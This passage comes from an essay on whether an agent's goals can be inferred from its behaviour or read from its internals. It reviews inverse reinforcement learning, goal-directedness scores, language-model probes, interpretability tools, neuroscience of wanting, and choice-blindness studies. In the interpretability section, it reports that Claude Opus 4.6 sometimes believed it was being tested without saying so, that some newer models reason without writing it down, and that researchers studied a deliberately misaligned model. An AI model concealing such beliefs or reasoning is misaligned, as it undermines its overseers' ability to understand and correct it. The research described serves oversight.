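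A better argument from Armstrong and Mindermann is that people who agree about what someone does often disagree about which parts were mistakes. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the judgement that something is a mistake depends on who is judging, it contains information that the behaviour doesn't, and writing it down takes extra bits. This is persuasive unless one of the judges is right and the shortest program for the behaviour happens to encode that judge's view.

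We don't know whether the conjecture is true. Even if it is false, the opposite explanation is still a problem, because its program is about as short as the sensible one's. Changing "take the best action" to "take the worst" adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for short programs offers hardly any protection against getting a person's values exactly backwards.

### What people assume about one another

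People infer what others want from their behaviour every day. One commenter on Armstrong's essay described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The commenter could have used the knife on themselves but didn't, and anyone watching would reject the theory that they wanted to be stabbed and kept failing to do it. The commenter thought a few such tests would rule out most of the dangerous reward functions.

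Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to reject, but he doubted that a handful of tests would leave a safe one, because so many other bad ones would remain. He also pointed out that the sandwich counts against a wish to be stabbed only if people usually do what they want when it is this easy, which is an assumption about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what counts as roughly rational, or about which wants are likely, that can't be learned from observation alone. They conclude that people must share many of these assumptions, since people's judgements about one another often agree.

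Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what happens when an AI assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep writing it and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. An AI that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

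If the AI asked the student, the answer would be one more piece of behaviour to interpret. A student who says "I wanted to finish on time" may have wanted that and said so honestly, or may have wanted to miss the deadline and been ashamed of it. To use the answer as evidence, the AI has to assume something about when people know what they want and report it truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. This directly affects the reflective view, which holds that a person's considered answer settles what they want. A complete record of the person's answers does not establish that the considered ones deserve this authority. The claim that they do is also a normative assumption, and although it may be a good one, those who hold the view have to defend it on other grounds.

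### Can a machine learn how people plan?

If some assumptions are unavoidable, it makes sense to look for weak ones. Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn both the planner and the reward from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a demonstrator who always maximises one reward looks just like one who always minimises its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the AI already knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks.

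They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by small rewards along the way, and half of them also acted with random noise. After inferring a reward function, the researchers worked out the best plan for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan would earn. The plans earned 67 per cent on average when the researchers assumed that every agent was optimal, and 80 per cent when they assumed that every agent was rational with some noise. When the machine learned the planner instead, the plans earned 86 per cent if it started from a near-optimal planner and 90 per cent if it knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks.

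Without the near-optimal start, the same learning method earned only 3 per cent of the reward, but it predicted the agents' moves better. With a perfectly rational agent in new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of the moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version with that start. A third method, which planned almost exactly as the agent did, earned 98 per cent of the reward but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves. Several moves are often equally good, so even a correct model can predict the wrong one. The experiment illustrates the theorem, because the method that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

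The experiment gives some support to weak assumptions, but it used simulated agents, most of which were close to optimal. It also relied on known rewards. Researchers can look these up in a simulation, but for a real person, someone has to say what the person wanted in thousands of cases. Knowing the exact form of a bias would be better still, and it can even make an irrational person's goals easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case with a hole and two rewards. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its path doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic person risks going near the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows their preference to a learner only if it knows they are over-optimistic.

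In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace a model of the demonstrator's biases with a limit on how much those biases lower the demonstrator's score. Someone declares this limit, a number ε, for each demonstrator. The method then keeps all the reward functions under which every demonstrator scores within their own ε of the best possible score.

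Suppose three dishes, A, B and C, have non-negative values that add up to 1. One diner always orders A, and we assume A is within 0.1 of the best choice. C could still be worth up to 0.55, with A at 0.45 and B at 0. If a second diner always orders B, also within 0.1 of the best, then C can be worth at most 0.4, with A and B at 0.3 each. Neither diner has to choose the best dish, and each new diner can narrow the range of possible values. Kim and colleagues prove that with the right variety of demonstrators, the method can recover the rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody demonstrates it.

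This is real progress, but the method relies on ε being right, much as earlier methods relied on people being rational. If C is worth 1 and both diners choose very badly, the declared limit of 0.1 is false and the method will reject the true reward function. If we declare a limit of 1 to be safe, the diners' choices exclude nothing. Even with correct limits, a reward function that values all three dishes equally always passes, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing among the remaining functions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications, and examines how much of that error has to be removed. Researchers can't settle this by observing more behaviour, but they can work out which mistakes would do the most harm.

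### The easy problem that is still hard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Shah and colleagues credit with an early version of the impossibility result, imagined that we had unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the usual difficulties of gathering data and running large programs, but he thought it was still wide open.

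Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here the predictions are already perfect. An AI that acts on them will do exactly what the person would have done, including making the same mistakes. That is good enough for driving across town, but to design a city better than any human planner could, an AI has to know which parts of the planners' behaviour to keep and which to correct. Christiano therefore saw explaining human error as the main part of the problem. He doubted that an account of human error would be any easier to write than a complete account of human behaviour. He also thought we might only learn from advances in cognitive science that the question was badly posed.

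One promising idea is to give more weight to easy choices. If we offer to shoot someone in the foot, they will decline. If we then ask them whether some very distant digit of pi is even, and threaten to shoot them in the foot for a wrong answer, they will have to guess, and may guess wrong. An AI that assumed every choice shows what a person wants would conclude from a wrong guess that people sometimes want to be shot in the foot. An AI that assumed people have limited computing power would trust the first choice and attribute the second to the difficulty of the calculation. This seems right, and is probably close to how people interpret one another. It is less helpful for questions such as what kind of city to build, where there is no easy version of the choice.

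### Is there a fact that behaviour fails to show?

The theorem establishes less than Armstrong claimed at the start of his essay, where he declared that humans and all other agents have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. If someone multiplies two whole numbers and tells us only that the result is 12, we can't tell whether they multiplied 3 by 4 or 2 by 6, but there is still a fact about which they did. A goal realist can treat the theorem in the same way. The robot that plans its route and the robot that looks it up in an enormous list have the same policy, and the realist never expected to tell them apart by their policy.

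Armstrong's own example, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, is harder for the realist. An agent called H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider has a third button, X. H's entire algorithm is to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch to its other button whenever someone presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

Suppose H runs for ten turns. It presses B(0) on the first four, someone presses X once, and H then presses B(1) on the remaining six. If H wants to press B(0), it scores 4 out of 10, and pressing X was like forcible brain surgery that stopped it from pursuing its goal. If H wants to press B(1), it scores 6, and pressing X was like releasing it from an unwelcome social obligation. If H wants to press B(0) before the switch and B(1) after it, it scores 10, and pressing X only changed what it enjoys. Pressing X was therefore an assault,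 a rescue or neither, depending on what H wants. Nothing favours one of these interpretations over the others, even though we know everything about H's behaviour and internal workings.

One commenter objected that H resembles a human even less than a thermostat does, since a thermostat at least measures something and corrects it. Another asked what the values of a pen are, given that it writes until someone presses the button that retracts its tip. This second commenter thought that talk of rewards applies to an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the one that scores best, as a chess program does, and not to H or the pen. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those people haven't examined much, are like H and its buttons, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value push them one way or the other.

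The pen is a good reason to think that some things have a policy but no goal. If a goal is only a way of describing a policy, as reductionists hold, then the theorem implies that nothing in the world determines a single reward function until somebody adds a normative assumption. Dennett's version already contains such an assumption, because anyone who takes the intentional stance starts by treating the system as rational. This assumption rules out the anti-greedy thermostat and the one that wants nothing, but it still allows disputes like Brown and Jones's over Ella. A realist can accept the theorem and still say that people have definite wants, if people are built more like the robot with the map than like H. Nobody can learn that from a policy, because a policy doesn't include how a person arrives at each action.

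## Do wider tests or a look inside settle the matter?

Researchers who want more evidence than past behaviour can test an agent in new situations or look inside it. The planner-reward theorem limits what tests can do, because it applies even to an observer who knows the agent's complete policy, and a test only reveals more of that policy. But tests can rule out a great deal if we also make a modest assumption about rationality. Most people will accept, for example, that a mouse that keeps running to the cheese isn't trying to avoid it.

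### Giving a mouse a score

Dennett thought that a system has goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure based on this idea. They define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming the agent is optimising that function.

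In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, sees where the cheese is, and moves towards or away from it. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. We don't know how good the mouse is at getting what it wants, so the method tries every possible level of success. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid adding assumptions about the mouse. It then picks the level that best predicts what the mouse does and compares that prediction with a coin toss.

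If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. If the prediction instead gives each move a probability of 0.5, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

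An agent always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect. While the vents are open, the thermostat scores equally well for keeping the upstairs and the downstairs at 20 degrees. If someone blocks the vents, its upstairs score falls to 0, although its policy hasn't changed. The score therefore depends on both the thermostat and the house.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest putting a minus sign in front of the score of any agent that does worse than chance. This makes a small normative assumption that an agent that reliably misses the cheese doesn't want it. Without that assumption, the score can't distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that loves it and always goes the wrong way.

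The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter chooses to measure. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the experimenter has to leave the agent's own actions out of those outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative.

### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

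Rajcic and Søgaard used problems like these to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They regard some of their examples as technical and easy to fix. For example, if there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about, so it will look just like a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. The formula gives both a score of 0. This is harmless if we treat the score as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none. The experimenter can also fix the problem by putting cheese in the grid.

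In another of their examples, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Goal-directedness therefore takes a lot of computation to measure, but it is no less objective.

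The question of whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese or any cheese applies much more widely, because a goal is hard to distinguish from the same goal with an extra condition. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best behaviour for an agent that had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, and they widened the region from one square to four. The agent always made for the nearest goal squares. As the region grew, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When the method instead selected the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high, because the selected goal was to reach only the nearest squares.

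Starting the agent somewhere else could correct this mistake. But there is always another condition to test, and the agent may have no settled response to some conditions.

Means and ends are hard to separate too. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect some outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A mouse that wants to end its hunger, and can do so only by eating cheese, will appear at least as keen on eating cheese as on ending its hunger. To find out which it wants, someone would have to feed it another way and see whether it still ran to the cheese.

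Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They are right, but it doesn't follow that goal-directedness depends on the observer. Speed isn't a property of an object alone either. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but everyone who measures against the carriage should get the same answer. Similarly, once we have specified the outcomes and the utility function, the mouse scores 0.19 whoever calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard may still be right that there is no fact about which specification is correct. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

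### Guaranteeing the outcome

An experimenter can also find out why an agent acts by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent still acts. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if she knew they would grow anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. In another of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

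The test doesn't require the experimenter to know the agent's goal in advance. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and reaching the end matched perfectly in training. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, where it was sure to get it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. The coin had therefore not been its reason for going right. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course. A single new test was enough to distinguish the first agent's two possible goals.

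Ward and colleagues then tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

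In a stranger case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped when the user didn't need teaching. Ward and colleagues give two more plausible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case its beliefs changed. Or it may have known all along, but the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case its goals changed. Both explanations fit the two conversations.

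Ward and colleagues proved that their test identifies an agent's real intentions if the agent always makes the best choice for its goals, whatever the experimenter changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. This is another normative assumption. It is reasonable for Bob, but optimistic for a language model, whose answer may depend on a small change of wording.

### Why beliefs and wants have to be inferred together

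The C-4 case illustrates a general problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets us guess the third. We know roughly what a dog wants, so if it creeps towards unattended food, we can infer that it believes nobody is watching. We are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, and its beliefs change with context much more easily than an animal's.

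Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. She may think there is a 10 per cent chance of rain and count getting soaked as a loss of 10 points, or she may think there is a 50 per cent chance and count it as a loss of 2. Either way, her expected loss without the umbrella is 1 point, so she will take it if she counts carrying it as a loss of less than 1 point.

We can't separate what an agent believes from what it wants by looking only at its choices, even if we assume that it is perfectly rational. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action a with the highest sum of p(s) u(a, s) over the possible states of the world s, where p(s) is the probability it gives to each state and u(a, s) is the utility of the action in that state. If we replace p with any other beliefs q that give every state some chance, and replace each u(a, s) with u(a, s) p(s)/q(s), every term in the sum stays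 the same. The agent therefore makes the same choices, however many options it has.

We can separate beliefs from desires if we can fix one of the two. If the woman can see that it is pouring, we know what she believes about the rain, and we can learn how much she minds getting wet from what she would pay for a taxi. This assumes that the rain changes her beliefs but not her dislike of getting wet. That is safe enough for a woman at a window, but the C-4 case suggests that it may be false for a language model, because one added sentence might change either its beliefs or its desires.

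Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it trained, but that the observer cannot see its model of how the world works. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer tries to predict how it will treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

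Two in five patients in its training already had that blood pressure. All of them did well on the first treatment, and half did well on the second. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect the first treatment to help anywhere from two to five patients in every five, and the second to help one to four. The advantage of the first treatment could be as low as 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4 or as high as 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8. Since it could be negative or positive, we can't rule out either choice.

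Watching the AI succeed in more environments narrows the range. But if its goal is hidden too, and we assume nothing about how that goal relates to the patients' health, Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can infer nothing about what it will choose in the new setting. If we assume a partial link, the observer can infer something, but less than if the goal were known. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient really does well. The lowest possible advantage of the first treatment then falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

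*General agents contain world models* (2025) is more encouraging about whether agents have beliefs. It proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't establish what the agent uses the model for, or whether it plans with the model at all.

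### Reading a language model's map

Being able to read an agent's beliefs directly would help researchers. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

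They first looked at its behaviour alone. The model made a best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the picture. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

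Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This association could work as a mistaken belief that the task might require a key, or as a weak desire for keys, and we can't tell which from the model's moves.

The researchers then trained a probe, like the one for Othello-GPT, to identify what each square contained from the model's internal activity. It was right for up to about 75 per cent of squares. It was poor at finding walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next moves. Using activity from before the model reasoned in words, it got the first move right 42 per cent of the time and all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Using activity from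 after the reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to judge the model by its apparent beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. Many of the mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on wrong beliefs about where things were. Judging the model by its behaviour alone would have made it look less goal-directed than it was.

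The 58 per cent figure is probably too high. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so some mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87 per cent against 83), so the decoded map can't be exactly what the model was using. There is little evidence that the model used the map at all. Editing Othello-GPT's inner board changed its moves to match, but editing a single layer of this model had no effect. Its choices changed only when researchers edited every layer at once.

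We also learn much more from the study about the model's beliefs than about its goals. Like Othello-GPT's board, the map would be just as useful to a model with the opposite goal. The researchers supplied the goal in the prompt and assumed it again when they worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Using a known goal to check the model's beliefs is a sound way to complete the triad, but it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had supplied.

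Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes could ever do that. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks to sort data points, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the networks only sorted points and did not act to bring about an outcome. They also say that two systems could have the same goal but work completely differently inside. That is mostly a practical difficulty, since researchers could build a separate probe for each system.

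Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about a mouse that learns to search for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would find only "yellow", and whether the mouse wants cheese would depend partly on where it had learned to search. This is the same problem as the frog's flies and black dots, and better instruments won't solve it. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice's brains tracked how far they had got through a task and did not need to represent a particular goal. A probe that looked for the goal might find nothing, even though the mouse reliably reached it.

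Still, looking inside can make the planner-reward theorem much less troubling. A satnav adds up the travel time for each route and picks the lowest total. The theorem permits the explanation that the satnav wants long journeys and always chooses badly. Its code doesn't strictly refute this, because it selects the lowest number without labelling low numbers as good. But we can rule it out by assuming only that a system wants whatever its selecting step selects for, which hardly anyone would dispute. That assumption is harder to apply to a system with several such steps that conflict.

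### What researchers can read from models now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that has spent years studying how neural networks produce their behaviour. The team originally aimed to understand the mechanisms fully by breaking a network into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that the team had turned towards safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

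Lindsey also said the work is becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more of its thinking. And investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a model's internal states into words. The team trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy rebuilds the state badly, so training favours informative descriptions. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. *Circuits Updates*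 (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports progress on a different tool, which identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, including intermediate steps in its reasoning.

The best-known finding from the translations is that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. This belief is easier to check than a goal because the researchers know whether they are running a test. There is also some evidence about goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the translations, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. But because the misalignment was planted, there was a known answer to compare with. For a goal that arose by accident, researchers would have to check the translation against behaviour or against the model's reports about itself,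 which have their own problems.

A translation into English is also only as precise as English. We can't tell from "wants to please the user" whether the model would rather have a contented user or a high rating. Smith and colleagues think that some such questions have no answer even for people. Someone who arrives at work without their keycard may say that they left it at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, in which case even a perfect brain scan couldn't answer the question.

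### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists looking inside animals for something like a reward function have found at least two candidates. Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan began with the faces animals make. Rats, apes and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a measure of liking that doesn't depend on what an animal chooses.

Many scientists in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine-releasing nerve fibres in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them by tube. But when the researchers dripped sugar water into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before. They apparently still liked sugar, though they no longer did anything to get it.

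Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the opposite pattern in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no more liking for the food and, if anything, more disgust. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a certain lever appeared just before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They wanted the salt water even though they had not yet tasted it while craving salt and had always disliked it before.

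A rat's face doesn't prove what it feels, and rats can make these faces even after surgeons disconnect most of the forebrain. But in intact rats, the faces depend on how good the taste is for the animal at the time, as a measure of liking should. Rats gape at a sweet taste that has previously made them ill, and rats that need salt lick their lips at strong salt water.

Something similar happens in people. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, and the urge usually fades when doctors reduce the dose. Berridge also argued, with Terry Robinson, that addictive drugs can make the brain's wanting system increasingly sensitive, so that addicts crave a drug intensely even as they enjoy it less.

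These experiments partly support the goal realists, because wanting and liking are states inside the animal that researchers can change separately, with predictable effects on behaviour. But they also count against the idea that looking inside an agent will reveal a single quantity that functions as reward. Unlike a satnav, which has one total and one selecting step, a rat has one system that mostly determines what it works for and another that mostly determines what it enjoys, so we have to decide which of them, if either, to treat as the rat's goal.

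Neither wanting nor liking reliably matches what a person values. Choices and effort largely follow wanting, so a machine that inferred values from what people do would conclude that the Parkinson's patient values gambling, even though the patient may be horrified by the gambling and ask for a lower dose. A machine that inferred values from what people like would avoid that mistake but make others. Some people would refuse the experience machine, however pleasant, and parents get up at four in the morning for a crying baby without enjoying it or expecting to.

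Berridge distinguishes the dopamine-driven urge from ordinary wanting, which involves having a goal in mind and believing that some action will help to achieve it. A gambler can feel the urge to bet while wanting, in the ordinary sense, to stop. Ordinary wanting seems closer to what people mean by their values than either the urge or the pleasure. The urge and the pleasure are still evidence about what someone values, but people rightly give them less weight when they learn that a drug is responsible. Brain research can show that a drug is responsible, but it can't show that this is a reason to discount the urge. That requires a normative assumption, though an easy one to defend.

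To discount an urge, a person also has to notice where it comes from. Some Parkinson's patients gambled for months before they or their doctors linked the gambling to the medication.

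## How well do people know what they want?

The Parkinson's patients had an unusual reason for misjudging themselves, but some psychologists have argued that healthy people are often just as wrong about why they do things. If so, this is a problem for the reflective view, because a considered answer can report an existing want only if people have some access to their wants. If the answer instead determines what a person wants, it has to affect what the person does afterwards.

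### Choosing between identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question.

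In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them could still recall the word pairs, but almost none gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

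Some of those reasons may have been true. If a hint raises the share of students who give the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway, perhaps because it was their mother's brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the people they questioned may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be bad at predicting which influences would matter.

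They argued that people explain their reactions by applying a theory about what usually causes them. A man explaining why he enjoyed a party thinks about why people generally enjoy parties, decides it was the company, and perhaps checks that no one he strongly disliked was there. An outsider could do nearly as well, so Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a person's report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation.

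Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied this test with a made-up job application. Students read a file about a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and in whether the student expected to meet her. The students judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, and then said how much each fact had influenced them.

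The researchers correlated the reported influences with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is an exact reversal. For intelligence, the students scored 0.94, but observers who had heard only a summary of the facts scored 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the students scored −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly.

So the students as a group were wrong about what had made them like the applicant. Their tie with the observers is weaker evidence, because the comparison used group averages, which can hide what only the individual would know. Suppose half of the students like clumsy people, half dislike them, and each student knows which. The average effect of the spilled coffee is then zero, and so is the average report. An observer who guesses zero does just as well, even though each student knows something the observer doesn't.

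Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted people's knowledge of the processes that produce these. A woman can know that she wants to leave her job but wrongly think the reason is her pay. The concession therefore gives the reflective view only limited support, because working out what she would want in a new situation also requires knowing why she wants to leave. If the real cause is her manager, a pay rise won't make her want to stay.

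People can also fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions shifted towards the positions they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions as their old ones.

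### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch such errors in one person at a time. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

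People noticed 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later said they had suspected something. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. A few gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations as confident, detailed and emotional after a swap as after a trial without one. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

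In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) ran a similar experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers compared two jams or two teas and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then had the shoppers try their supposed choice again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

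Someone who misses a swap may still have known what they wanted. They may have slightly preferred one face, pointed to it, and kept no firm memory of which it was. Most people would trust a photograph in their hand over an impression they had formed in a few seconds.

Participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment confirmed that the effect was real and that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which then displayed the wrong picture on eight trials. The participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps. Once the researchers had explained the trick, the participants identified 83 per cent of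 the swaps they had not reported, and they seldom picked a trial without a swap by mistake. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after a trial without one, even when they said nothing.

Ten people never objected to a wrong picture during the task. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whatever picture was on the screen.

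The later identifications are weaker evidence than they seem, because a participant who remembered their original choice could work out afterwards that the computer had shown the wrong picture, without having noticed at the time. Pupils may also widen at something a person never consciously registers. But 30 of the 41 participants had described the swaps before anyone explained them, which is much stronger evidence that they had noticed. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, closer to the original design, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Much of the effect with colour photographs, and perhaps less of it with faces, therefore seems to come from people noticing a swap but not mentioning it.

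Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This fits either account, since people may feel freer to correct an unreliable experimenter, or may be quicker to suspect that the experimenter has given them the wrong picture.

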